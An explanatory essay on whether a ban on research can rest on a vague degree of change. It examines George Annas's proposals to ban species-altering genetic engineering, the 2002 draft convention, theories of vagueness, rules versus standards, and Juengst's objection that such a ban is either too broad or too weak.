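# Can a Ban on Research or Technology Rest on a Vague Degree of Change?

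## What a threshold of degree is and why a ban needs one

Some laws ban a technology or line of research at any scale, while others ban it only past a certain degree of change, for example when an experiment alters the human species or transforms something "fundamentally". Ethicists have long debated the second kind of ban in human genetic engineering, and they disagree about whether anyone can say how much change is too much.

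Suppose one country forbids any inheritable genetic change to a human embryo, a second forbids more than twenty genetic changes, and a third forbids changes that alter the species. The first law draws a *categorical line*. It forbids a kind of act, so changing one letter of DNA breaks the law just as rebuilding a chromosome does. The second sets a *numerical threshold*, which a laboratory crosses when a measured quantity passes a stated number. The third sets a *threshold of degree*. It applies when a change is large enough, but it gives no measure of "large".

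A recent experiment can serve as a test case. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes how a team under the developmental biologist Dieter Egli made single-letter changes in the DNA of one-cell human embryos and followed each embryo for six or seven days. Nobody would claim that this altered the species. It also stays under twenty changes, provided that the editing tool made only the intended change and the statute defines what counts as one change. The categorical law probably forbids it, because a change in a one-cell embryo can reach every later cell, including those that make eggs or sperm. The drafters would still have to decide whether a change is "inheritable" in an embryo that nobody will implant, but they could settle that with one more sentence in the statute.

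The law already contains a categorical line of this kind. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, permits genetic changes to somatic cells, such as skin and muscle cells, but bars deliberate changes to the genes that pass to future generations (Baylis 2017, *Gene editing technology*). Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, found a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, for banning germline modification, meaning genetic changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that descendants can inherit. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, still defends the line, calling for a temporary moratorium on all heritable editing.

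The history of the germline ban suggests why someone might want a threshold of degree even when a categorical line is available. According to OUPblog (2020), people in the debate took somatic editing to concern the individual and germline editing to concern the species, and their moral limit was that nobody should try to change the species. Germline modification was therefore a *proxy*, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what its drafters care about. It is a loose proxy, because repairing one disease gene in one child barely changes the species. A drafter who fears a change in humanity as a whole, but doesn't object to the repair of a single gene, must refer to the size of the change, and the most direct way is to forbid changes that alter the species.

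The same drafter must then answer the hard question of which qualities of the human species we must preserve in order to preserve humanity. George Annas, a lawyer who has argued for a ban on species-altering experiments, asked this near the start of *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*. A person can have a little more or a little less of most of the qualities on any list given in reply.

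### Vagueness and the heap

The phrase "alters the species" is *vague* because it has borderline cases that knowing all the facts would not settle. The standard example of a vague word is "tall". A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that neither measurement nor analysis of the word will settle the matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that the same person may answer inconsistently. A court that had to apply a vague word to a borderline case would have reason to expect the same disagreement and inconsistency.

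Philosophers bring out the difficulty with the sorites paradox, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. Tradition credits it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. A single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor do a million. The argument carries over to the species law:

- One inherited genetic change does not alter the species.
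- If *n* changes do not alter the species, then *n* + 1 changes do not.
- Therefore no number of changes alters the species.

The reasoning also works in reverse. If a million changes alter the species, so do 999,999, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single change does too. The ban would then cover every change, whereas reasoning upwards from one change leaves it covering none.

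According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, with only slight differences between neighbours and a clear case at each end. Genetic changes are harder to order, since one may matter more than a thousand others. This probably makes the drafter's position worse, because a change to the species can be larger or smaller in the number of genes, the effect on each person and the number of people who carry it, and each of these dimensions has borderline cases.

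Most theorists think the paradox has a solution, though they disagree about what it is. Epistemicists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary whose location nobody can know. If they are right, some particular number of grains makes the first heap, and the second premise is false. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true when it is true on every admissible way of making the vague word precise. On that view, a million grains make a heap, one grain does not, and statements about cases in between are neither true nor false. A laboratory could not use either theory to work out which side of the line a borderline experiment falls on, but neither theory supports the conclusion that a vague ban forbids nothing or that it forbids everything. People use "heap" and "tall" successfully all the time, and a vague law can likewise have clear cases of what it forbids and what it allows.

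In the "forced march" version of the paradox, a speaker has to classify the cases in a series one by one and finds no step at which to change the answer. An agency could face the same problem if it approves experiments one at a time and each goes only slightly further than the last. It could also face the problem if a developer uses *splitting*, which means reaching a forbidden total change through steps that are each small enough to be lawful.

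Adding an official category of "doubtful" changes between the lawful and the forbidden would not solve the problem, because the border between lawful and doubtful would also have borderline cases. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, although some think it is an illusion.

Several other defects look like vagueness and call for different remedies. Ambiguity is the possession of more than one meaning. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or it can mean a young person. "Alters the species" could likewise mean that a change spreads through the human population, or that it produces beings who no longer belong to it. A legislature can cure this by saying which meaning it intends, and the meaning it picks may still be vague, just as "young person" is. (Usage varies here: the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. For legal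 drafting the separation is worth keeping, because the cures differ.)

A term is general if it covers many things. "Any inheritable genetic change" covers an enormous range of acts, but breadth alone doesn't create borderline cases. The term "prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers, yet every number either is prime or isn't.

Scientific uncertainty is ignorance of facts that more inquiry could supply. Egli's team followed its embryos partly to learn whether the edit had passed to every cell, a question that observation could answer. Philosophers call a borderline case *relative* if some further test could decide it and *absolute* if no possible test could. No amount of genome data, for example, will settle how much change amounts to altering the species. A regulator who mistakes a relative case for an absolute one will stop investigating too early, and one who makes the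 opposite mistake will commission studies that cannot help.

A legislature can stipulate a precise meaning for a vague word. An ordinary speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, but a statute can adopt that definition for its own purposes. This gives the law a sharp boundary by replacing the question of whether someone is a child in the ordinary sense with the question of whether they are under eighteen. The statutory definition may fit the ordinary meaning well or badly.

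### Clear rules that fit badly

Vagueness and bad fit are separate faults, and a law can have either one without the other. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is about as precise as law gets, but it fits its purpose badly in two ways. It is *over-inclusive*, meaning that it prohibits acts that its purpose gives no reason to prohibit, such as driving carefully at 33 on an empty road. It is also *under-inclusive*, meaning that it allows acts that its purpose gives reason to prohibit, such as driving past a school in fog at 29. The instruction "drive safely" states the purpose exactly but is vague, so drivers and police are left to argue about what it requires.

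In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver compared three ways a regulator could word a rule on when commercial pilots must stop flying. The first grounds every pilot at sixty. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Everybody understands the age rule, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. "Unreasonable risk" seems faithful to the regulator's aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

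Diver used "transparency" for the clarity of a rule's words, "congruence" for the rule's fit with its purpose, and "accessibility" for its ease of use. He also described how one might measure them by asking a sample of the people subject to a rule to decide a set of hypothetical cases. Transparency would be how far they agree with one another, congruence how far they agree with the answers the rulemaker wanted, and accessibility how quickly they decide. A rule that barred anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from flying would produce perfect agreement among respondents but do nothing for safety. A rule that said "Immorality is prohibited" would fit its purpose but produce little agreement about which cases it covers.

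The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the age-60 rule, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) used it as an official case study in how specific a regulation should be. Age is a proxy for fitness to fly, as germline modification was for altering the species. Diver thought the obvious fix, an exemption for healthy older pilots, would raise the same problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of running five miles in forty minutes is precise but has little to do with flying.

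The two faults interact. Officials who apply a vague standard will misread it in some cases, so a law that fits its purpose on paper can be over- or under-inclusive in practice. As Diver put it, a drafter who makes a rule clearer may merely exchange errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. Which error does more harm depends on the subject. The twenty-change law would forbid twenty-one harmless repairs and permit a single change with enormous consequences. The law against altering the species avoids both results on paper, but leaves researchers to guess which changes it forbids.

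### Who pays for precision

Lawyers usually call a speed limit a rule and "drive safely" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when they are given their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. A rule typically takes more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance where the line belongs, while a standard typically takes more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts.

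The comparison reduces to simple algebra. Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, *r* and *s* the costs of applying each of them once, and *n* the number of times someone has to apply the law. The rule is cheaper overall when

$$R - S < n\,(s - r).$$

A large *n* is a reason to prefer a rule to a standard. Species-altering experiments would be rare, but *n* also includes every laboratory that must ask its lawyers whether a planned experiment is legal, and there could be a great many of those for each prosecution. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas the content of a standard is decided after they have acted.

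*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explicitly distinguishes how precise a law is from when it gets its content. A statute might forbid "species-altering" work and direct an agency to publish a detailed list of what counts before any experiment begins. The statute would be vague, but researchers would still have a rule to follow. If a court instead announced a limit of twenty changes for the first time at a trial, the limit would be precise but would come too late for the defendant to follow it.

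Diver's account also helps explain why people write vague bans. A formula like "unreasonable risk" becomes more attractive as more people must agree on a text and as their values diverge, because it requires so little agreement. Treaty negotiators are presumably an extreme case.

### Bans, licences and triggers

How precise a threshold must be depends on what happens to a person who crosses it. A *ban* forbids an act, with or without exceptions that an authority may grant. A licensing scheme is a ban organised around such exceptions, in which nobody may act without permission and officials decide each application. Science News' *Strict new guidelines lay out a path to heritable human gene editing* reports a commission's proposal of this type, which set out criteria and held that a country unable to ensure all of them should not approve heritable editing. A *trigger* is a threshold that imposes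 duties, such as reporting or testing, and allows anyone who performs them to go ahead.

The consequences of misclassifying a borderline experiment depend on the kind of rule. Under a reporting trigger, the laboratory files an unnecessary report or fails to file a required one. Under a licensing scheme, the laboratory asks first, so a mistake delays its work or, at worst, stops a harmless project. Under a criminal ban with nobody to ask, the researcher learns of the mistake at trial and may be convicted, and others may abandon lawful work to stay well clear of a threshold they cannot locate. Failing to ban a dangerous act is also a serious mistake, because the act remains lawful.

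These drawbacks explain why, as Diver noticed, lawmakers tend to write prohibitions more precisely than licensing standards. Licensing standards mainly guide officials, who use them to predict how applicants will behave in large, complicated matters where simple rules sort applicants poorly. A prohibition addresses everyone, and courts construe criminal statutes strictly so that people can rely on the usual meaning of the words. Yet Diver also argued that lawmakers should prefer flexible or intricate wording wherever misclassification would do serious harm. Both considerations apply to a criminal ban on species-altering research. The ban needs a sharp line to give people fair warning, but the line must also follow the ban's purpose closely, because misclassification could forbid valuable medicine or permit an irreversible change.

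Some critics argue that a ban cannot rest on a threshold of degree, because any reading of the threshold will either forbid acceptable work or leave nobody provably in breach. A more hopeful view is that it can, as long as a suitable body, such as a court or a specialist agency, applies the threshold and clarifies its meaning over time. Lawmakers could instead replace the vague phrase with a categorical line or a number, which would be clearer but would fit some cases badly. People writing laws on artificial intelligence face the same choice when they decide whether to draw the line by the amount of computation used to train a system or by what the system can do.

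## The case for banning species-altering experiments

George Annas proposed his ban in 2000, soon after two experiments that he saw as steps towards redesigning human beings. In 1997 the embryologist Ian Wilmut announced that his team had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. In 1999 Joe Tsien of Princeton reported engineering mice with better memories and predicted that everyone would want smarter babies. Annas thought the mice mattered more, because most parents hope their children will have better lives than their own, and few want a genetic copy.

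Annas thought the boundary that mattered was "set by the nature of the species itself", and he wanted the law to forbid experiments that crossed it. He wrote that he had never found either of the two lines regulators already had particularly useful for regulation. One separated somatic from germline changes, and the other separated treating disease from enhancing healthy people.

### A general definition and two tests

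Annas's ban would cover "any experimental intervention aimed at altering a fundamental beneficial characteristic of being human". Because of the words "aimed at", it would not cover a treatment that changed such a characteristic by accident. The word "beneficial" would allow experiments to remove harmful characteristics, presumably including inherited diseases. "Fundamental" sets how large a change must be to fall under the ban, and Annas described at least two ways an intervention could reach that threshold.

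One way to alter the human species is to take a beneficial trait that every human being necessarily has and make it optional. Annas's example is cloning. Once a laboratory produces one person by cloning, sexual reproduction is no longer a necessary feature of being human, even for people who would never consider cloning themselves. This test assumes that everyone accepts the clone as human, because a clone who wasn't considered human would be no exception to the rule that humans reproduce sexually.

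The other way is to produce someone whom we would no longer identify as a member of our species, or who could not reproduce sexually with a human being. Inserting an artificial chromosome could make such reproduction impossible. Changing the number of arms, legs or eyes, or adding wings or gills, could make the person unrecognisable as one of us. Recognition is the vaguer criterion, because whether "we" would still identify somebody as human depends on who is asked, and no experiment could settle it. Whether two people can have children together is mostly a question of fact, though it is hard to answer for an embryo.

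Annas proposed international oversight, rather than a ban, for experiments that aim to improve memory, immunity, strength or other characteristics "that some existing humans have". He wanted oversight because such experiments endanger children and encourage people to treat children as manufactured products, and because education, exercise, medicine and surgery are less dangerous ways to reach the same goals. He left somatic treatments that cure or prevent disease to national regulators.

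Some experiments fall between the tiers. Suppose an edit made a child grow up three times as strong as anyone now living. No existing human has that characteristic, so the edit doesn't fit the description of the second tier. Yet most people would still recognise the child as human, and people already vary in strength. The definition then depends on whether the change is "fundamental", the vague word the tests were supposed to explain.

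### Rights, irreversible harm and the missing mandate

Annas's main argument rests on human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 and the treaties that followed it recognise a dignity shared by all members of the human species. Annas argued that the ideas of dignity and rights grew out of what distinguishes humans from other animals, so altering human nature threatens dignity, rights and the belief in human equality. He expected engineered people to regard the rest of humanity much as the Spanish conquerors had regarded the peoples of the Americas, unless ordinary humans destroyed them first. He therefore called species-altering genetic engineering "a potential weapon of mass destruction". *Genism, Racism, and the Prospect of Genetic Genocide* (Annas, 2001), a speech prepared for the World Conference against Racism, adds that genetic technologies could change how people see one another.

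His historical evidence supports only part of this argument. The conquerors and the Nazis did treat other people as subhuman, but their victims belonged to the same species as they did, so common membership protected nobody. Whatever protection people have now comes from laws that recognise it. Somebody who accepts Annas's history could therefore prefer to extend those laws explicitly to engineered people. Annas half conceded the point when he wrote that the better human would become oppressor or oppressed "at least in the absence of a universal concept of human dignity". His case for a ban then depends on a prediction that such a concept would fail when people most needed it, and the past thousand years give that prediction some support. (*Is selecting better than modifying?*, a later paper on germline editing, raises a different doubt, that there is no single human genome to protect.)

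The argument also supports the first test much better than the second. People might well refuse to count someone with gills as human. But a clone remains a recognised member of the species under the first test, so the case against cloning needs a different argument. Annas objected that cloning would harm the cloned child's liberty, and that laboratories would probably need cloning techniques to do germline engineering efficiently.

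He also feared irreversible harm, and wanted international deliberation before anyone carried out "irrevocable" experiments. His clearest example, transplanting animal organs into people, has little to do with genetic engineering but could release a new and lethal virus. The Roslin Institute, where Wilmut worked, gave up its research on pig organs in August 2000 for that reason. Annas put such work in a separate class of "species-endangering" experiments, which the same treaty would cover. Inherited changes are harder to assess. In Boston University School of Public Health's *Scientists Should Not Edit Genomes of Human Embryos* (2015), Annas pointed out that an edited embryo's children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren all become part of an experiment they cannot consent to. This objection is serious, but it applies to any risky inherited edit, however little it changes the species.

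Annas's remaining argument is that no individual scientist, corporation or country has the "social or moral warrant" to change human nature, because only the species can agree to take a risk that affects all of it. He compared a species-altering experiment without democratic authorisation to terrorism. He did not think that changing human nature was always wrong. This argument explains why he wanted an approval procedure, since a permanent prohibition would also prevent humanity from agreeing to a change.

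James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought that seeking such agreement would be a "complete disaster" because religious groups would never agree with one another and the result would be the lowest common denominator. Annas answered that without shared rules the market would determine what counts as a better human being. Both could be right, since an international body might be slow and timid but still better than leaving the matter to the market.

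### An agency to decide the hard cases

Annas wanted a treaty for the protection of the human species, and he sketched how it would work:

1. States agree that nobody may use a species-altering or species-endangering technique on people until an international body has approved it.
2. The treaty creates an administrative agency, which writes rules for experiments that carry a high risk to the species.
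3. A researcher who wants to perform such an experiment applies to the agency and bears the burden of proof.
4. The agency grants or refuses the application.
5. If somebody goes ahead without approval, the agency decides whether that person broke the treaty. It has no criminal jurisdiction of its own, but it can refer the case to the International Criminal Court.

Drafting the treaty would take time, he admitted, and meanwhile governments, companies and professional associations could declare such experiments off-limits themselves.

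The third step applies the precautionary principle, which Annas took from the environmental movement. According to this principle, people should guard against a serious threat before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor enforcing an ordinary prohibition would have to show that an experiment altered the species, whereas Annas's scheme requires researchers to apply and justify an experiment before starting it, with any doubt counting against them.

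The phrase "species-altering" therefore doesn't need to be as precise as it would in a criminal statute. It determines when people need permission, and the agency can supply the detail through its rules and decisions. Annas also referred to a treaty banning "specific" species-altering techniques, which suggests he expected a published list.

However, not every question can be left to the agency, because a researcher who believes that an experiment falls below the threshold will not apply for approval under the ban. If the agency disagrees, it has to decide what "fundamental" means after the experiment, and might then make a criminal referral. The second tier reduces this danger considerably. An experiment to improve memory or strength would need international oversight anyway, so in most borderline cases the researcher would already be dealing with an international authority. A mistake about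 the threshold would then mean following the wrong procedure, and the authority could correct it before any harm occurred.

Annas did not specify what a researcher would have to prove, and he left unclear how the agency's decisions would relate to the vote he wanted on altering the species. He wrote that this vote should follow a worldwide debate and take place in a body that represents the world's population, for which the United Nations was the only candidate. Perhaps the vote would authorise a kind of change, and the agency would then approve particular experiments.

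### The draft convention of 2002

Within two years Annas had endorsed a different kind of ban. In September 2001 about 140 people attended a conference at Boston University called "Beyond Cloning: Protecting Humanity from Species-Altering Procedures". According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembering George Annas (1945-2025)* (2025), the organisers and speakers wanted every country to outlaw genetic techniques that would "fundamentally change the nature of the human species". A 2001 newsletter from the Center also reported a call to ban cloning and "species-altering procedures". These calls still described what should be banned in terms of degree.

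The treaty text that came out of the conference bans procedures regardless of how much they change anyone. Annas had drafted it with two other lawyers, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, and several colleagues, and they revised it after a roundtable there. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) published it in *Protecting the Endangered Human* as a proposed Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Article 1 requires states to prohibit anyone from starting, or trying to start, a human pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that "have undergone intentional inheritable genetic modification". Article 2 does the same for cloning.

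The preamble still uses the older language. It expresses concern about altering "fundamental human characteristics" so far that a new species or subspecies might result. It also denies that any individual, nation or corporation has a warrant for "species-altering procedures, including cloning and genetic alteration of reproductive cells or embryos". Because of the word "including", every such alteration made to create a child counts as species-altering, even the repair of one letter of DNA. In effect, the drafters gave a vague term a precise meaning, and the articles then don't use the term at all.

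The proposed institution changed as well. Article 3 leaves the supervision of fertility clinics and embryo research to each state. Article 4 creates a secretariat and a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that join. Annas and colleagues wanted monitoring bodies that could publicly name and denounce violators, and they proposed two new international crimes, one for each forbidden kind of pregnancy. But they included no procedure for researchers to apply for exceptions, and Article 5 forbids states to exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. They revised their account of the precautionary principle to match, writing that the only way to shift the burden of proof was to outlaw the activity, so that its supporters would have to change the law before going ahead. They added that supporters would have to show that the activity was more likely to do good than harm.

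Applying both texts to the same cases shows how far they differ. Some entries are inferences, because Annas did not discuss every case in 2000.

| Procedure | Proposal of 2000 | Draft convention of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo | Ban unless the international body approves | Ban |
| Starting a pregnancy with an embryo engineered to grow gills | Ban unless the international body approves | Ban |
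| Giving an adult gills without any inheritable change | Ban unless the international body approves | Outside Articles 1 and 2 |
| Starting a pregnancy with an embryo edited for better memory | International oversight | Ban |
| Starting a pregnancy after repairing one disease gene in the embryo | International oversight | Ban |
| Editing an embryo for study and never implanting it | International rules on embryo research | National oversight |
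| Treating a patient's disease with a somatic genetic change | National regulation | Outside Articles 1 and 2 |

For the purpose Annas stated in 2000, the convention is too broad because it forbids repairing a single disease gene. It is also too narrow because it does not cover an adult given gills, whom others might equally refuse to treat as human. But almost anyone could easily tell whether a planned pregnancy would break it. Egli's experiment at Columbia would not break it, because the offence begins only with an attempt to start a pregnancy.

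### Why the line moved

Annas and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out the two tests when they presented the treaty. The idea behind the first test reappears only in their argument that cloning should not count as human reproduction, since it would make sexual reproduction optional. The rest of their article suggests several motives for the change.

Annas and colleagues had surveyed existing laws and found many defective. Spain and two Australian states prohibited creating genetically identical human beings, but that wording might not cover cloning, because a clone usually gets some of its DNA from the woman who supplies the egg. British lawmakers believed that a 1990 Act already prevented cloning, until the High Court held in November 2001 that the Act's definition of an embryo did not cover a cloned one. Parliament passed a new ban within weeks, and a higher court later reversed the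 ruling. Annas and colleagues also noted that US courts had struck down four states' bans on fetal research as unconstitutionally vague. These examples gave them good reason to avoid the word "fundamental" in a text that asks states to pass criminal laws.

The survey also warned that bans on embryo research would stop applying to a technique once doctors regarded it as standard practice. The 2000 definition has the same weakness, since it covers only "experimental" interventions. Articles 1 and 2 of the convention do not contain that word.

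Political agreement probably mattered too. On Diver's account, people with different values will settle on vague words, but here many governments had already agreed on precise ones. Germany, France, Norway, Sweden, Costa Rica and others prohibited inheritable changes or interventions on embryos, and Annas and colleagues believed an international consensus for a ban already existed. They may have been too hopeful, since separate UN negotiations over cloning alone ended in 2005 with a declaration and no treaty.

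Annas and colleagues also argued that cloning would inevitably lead to attempts at making "better" children, and that success would eventually produce a new species. On that view, a law that waits for a species-altering change acts too late, because people can approach that change through a series of smaller ones. But the argument needs evidence that permitting a minor repair makes the later steps likely and that regulators could not stop them. The account Annas and colleagues gave of parents and markets is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that the sequence is inevitable.

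### The footnote on the germline boundary

Footnote 85 of the 2000 article makes the change look less abrupt. In it, Annas wrote that the germline boundary, which he put at the centre of a treaty two years later, "may not ultimately be sustainable" because it depended mainly on worries about safety and slippery slopes.

Later in the same footnote, however, Annas suggested that germline changes might always be too unpredictable to attempt. He added that they had almost no medical use, because doctors could make them only in embryos outside the body, and a clinic that can identify a defective embryo can discard it and implant a healthy one. The remaining use was enhancement, but a doctor could better protect a child against disease after birth, and changes to looks, memory or athletic ability would probably be safer as somatic changes in an adult. Annas wrote that "ultimately we may come to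 the conclusion" that the law should prohibit all germline interventions.

So the 2002 ban had already been raised as a possibility in 2000. The footnote bases it on danger and lack of need, which have little to do with human nature, so the doubt about its permanence is hard to dismiss. If editing became safe and someone found a real use for it, both grounds would disappear. Annas and colleagues considered one such use, for a couple who both have sickle cell anaemia. Discarding affected embryos would not normally help these parents, because each has only the disease-causing version of the gene to pass on. They replied that the child might have other diseases, and that the edit might fail or do harm. Those are reasons to wait for better evidence, which could answer them.

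### What Annas said later

After 2002 Annas continued to defend the categorical line for the same reasons. In his 2015 article for Boston University School of Public Health, he called for a law against using gene editing on human embryos. Taken literally, that is broader than the convention, because it would also stop research on embryos that nobody intends to implant. He repeated that nobody had a warrant to change the nature of humanity, and added that proof of safety would not be enough without democratic deliberation. This addresses part of the worry in footnote 85, because a ban that also requires public consent before it is lifted does not lapse when the technique becomes safe.

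Annas (2019) still listed "genetic genocide" as a concern in his slides, *The Bioethics of Germline Gene Editing*. He also co-authored the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which defended the existing prohibitions in more than 50 countries as protections for human rights and equality. But in *Genome Editing 2020*, Annas (2021) described the attempts to regulate germline editing as "so far disastrously unsuccessful".

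In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had edited a gene related to HIV infection. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Footnote 85 had discussed immunity to HIV as a possible first enhancement and had pointed out that some people already have it. He's experiment would probably have belonged in the second tier under the tests of 2000, with memory and strength, but it would have been a crime under the convention. In Boston University School of Public Health's *How Did Claims of CRISPR Babies Hijack an International Gene-Editing Summit?* (2018), Annas called for a formal moratorium on implanting any genetically modified embryo "while we look deeper into what makes us human". He did not ask whether the edit had altered a fundamental human characteristic.

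## The objection that such a ban is too broad or too weak

He Jiankui's edit altered the human species a little in the sense that the twins may pass on DNA they would not otherwise have had, but in another sense it didn't, because they are ordinary human children. The bioethicist Eric Juengst used this ambiguity about what counts as altering the species to attack the ban that Annas and his colleagues proposed.

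Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise Juengst's argument. A species is not a fixed collection that can be preserved "like a can of fruit", because each birth and death changes it slightly. If "altering the species" means changing its genetic make-up at all, almost anything people do might count, since it might affect which genes the next generation has. Taken literally, such a ban would seem to require everyone to reproduce by cloning, which Annas also wanted to forbid. A narrower reading would cover only changes to the traits that define the species, or significant changes to human nature. But it would permit cloning and most germline modifications, the acts that the ban's drafters most wanted to stop.

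Juengst therefore put forward both halves of the dilemma. The argument becomes stronger with a further point about proof, which comes from biology and from other critics. Assembled from these parts, it runs as follows:

1. "Altering the human species" means either making any inheritable change to human DNA or creating a new species.
2. If it means making any inheritable change, the ban forbids edits that only prevent disease, which its purpose gives no reason to forbid.
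3. If it means creating a new species, the ban covers something that perhaps no single experiment can do, or that nobody can prove an experiment has done.
4. A ban that forbids acceptable work is too broad, and a ban whose breach nobody can prove is too weak.
5. Therefore the ban is either too broad or too weak.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the ban has to reject one of its premises. The first premise already leaves out Juengst's most extreme reading, on which ordinary reproduction alters the species. That reading is hard to reconcile with Annas's definition, which covers only experimental interventions "aimed at" changing a human characteristic, because parents who conceive a child in the usual way are not performing an experiment.

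### What the broad reading would forbid

No standard human genome exists, although a ban on altering "the human genome" seems to presuppose one from which an edit departs. *Is selecting better than modifying?* reports that an average person's genome has 4.1 to 5 million variants relative to the reference genome, the sequence geneticists use as a common point of comparison. The reference is a composite of DNA from several people. Everybody's genome differs from it, and evolution keeps changing the range of human genomes.

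The same problem arises in international law. Kabata and Thaldar (2023), in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, examined UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome. Its explanatory notes define the human genome as both the genes of each individual and the whole range of genes in the human race. Kabata and Thaldar think this definition is so broad that it is meaningless. It also helps explain why a ban can seem either too broad or too weak, since every successful edit to an embryo changes an individual genome, but very few edits would noticeably change the collective one.

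Replacing a disease-causing variant with the common healthy one adds nothing new to the collective genome, and only makes one variant slightly rarer and the other slightly more common. As *Is selecting better than modifying?* points out, clinics do this too when they screen embryos and discard the affected ones, which many countries allow. Someone who opposes any deliberate change in how common human gene variants are would also have to oppose screening, and someone who opposes only editing needs a reason other than its effect on the gene pool.

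Annas thought that screening made repairing disease genes nearly pointless. He was probably right for most couples, but about 19 per cent of IVF cases produce only one viable embryo. If one parent has a single copy of a gene for a dominant disease (one copy is enough to cause it), half of the couple's embryos will inherit the gene on average. Nearly one attempt in ten would therefore leave them with a single embryo that has the disease. They could try again, but that would mean more expense and strain. Screening also cannot normally help couples like the one with sickle cell anaemia whom Annas and his colleagues considered.

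The second premise is therefore true, although it concerns few people. While editing remains unsafe, the broad reading does these families little harm, because a responsible doctor would refuse to edit their embryos anyway. If the technique became safe, the broad reading would do them real harm.

### What it would take to create a new species

The third premise depends on how species form. Kornienko (2025) concluded in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* that parents almost certainly could not create a new human species by enhancing their children.

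Kornienko began with the number of genetic differences. Any two people differ at about 3 million letters of DNA, or one in every thousand. (The figure of 4.1 to 5 million compares one person with the reference genome.) Modern humans and Neanderthals differed at about three letters in every thousand, yet they had fertile children together. To be generous to those who fear a new species, she supposed that a difference of two letters in every thousand, or about 6 million, would be enough to create one. She thought enhancement was very unlikely to involve so many changes, and that even 6 million might not be enough.

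Biologists often give more weight to reproductive isolation, meaning that two groups do not have children with each other. Distance can isolate groups, but human populations lived on separate continents for many thousands of years and remained one species. Behaviour can isolate them much faster. In the Galápagos, some finches from another island bred with local birds, and within two generations their large-beaked descendants bred only with one another. Enhanced people might similarly lose interest in unenhanced partners. But Kornienko thought it hard to imagine that nobody would marry across the divide, unless a totalitarian state prevented it. Enhanced children would also differ greatly from one another, because some parents would want a musician and others an athlete.

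On this account, a new species is a population that stays apart for generations. A laboratory that produces one child has not created a species, and a prosecutor might have to wait until the child has grandchildren to find out whether a new species had begun. If "species" has its biological meaning, the third premise is very plausible.

Replacing "species" with "human nature" gives a similar result under the philosopher Norman Daniels's account, which Bostrom and Savulescu summarise. Daniels held that human nature can appear differently in different environments, that it includes only the traits people consider central (rationality, say, rather than nasal hair), and that it describes a population rather than an individual. Kornienko concluded from his work that a change to human nature must affect a trait that matters to us, be large, and spread widely through the population. If everyone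 became one centimetre taller, nobody would say that human nature had changed, but people probably would if everyone became taller than two metres. If only a few people could read minds, they would be remarkable exceptions and human nature would stay the same. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement*, a review of the book that contains both chapters, Daniels concluded that few if any proposed enhancements would have such far-reaching effects.

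Annas rejected this view when he wrote that changing a necessary trait in one member would change the definition of the species for everyone. He treated human nature as a list of features that every human has, so a single exception is enough to change it. Daniels treated it as a description of what humans are generally like, which one exception doesn't change. Similarly, one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but not the claim that ravens are typically black.

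On Annas's view, a single experiment can break the ban, which is what a defender of the ban needs. But hardly any interesting human trait is universal. Some people are born without legs, and some never learn to speak. Annas's first test does not protect these traits if such exceptions have already made them optional.

### Four cases

The table applies four tests to four cases. The first two tests are the broad and narrow readings in the dilemma, and Annas proposed the other two in 2000.

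| Case | Any inheritable change | Creation of a new species | A necessary trait becomes optional | Others would not recognise the person as human, or the person could not reproduce with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a common gene variant in an embryo | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| He's edits to the gene CCR5 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
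| An artificial chromosome that prevents reproduction with other people | Probably covered | One person is not a species | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Many small edits over several generations | Every edit covered | No single edit covered | Probably no single edit covered | The total perhaps covered, but no single edit |

Restoring a common variant is the critics' best example against the broad reading. The child ends up with the version of the gene that most people have, and only a ban on all inheritable changes would forbid this change.

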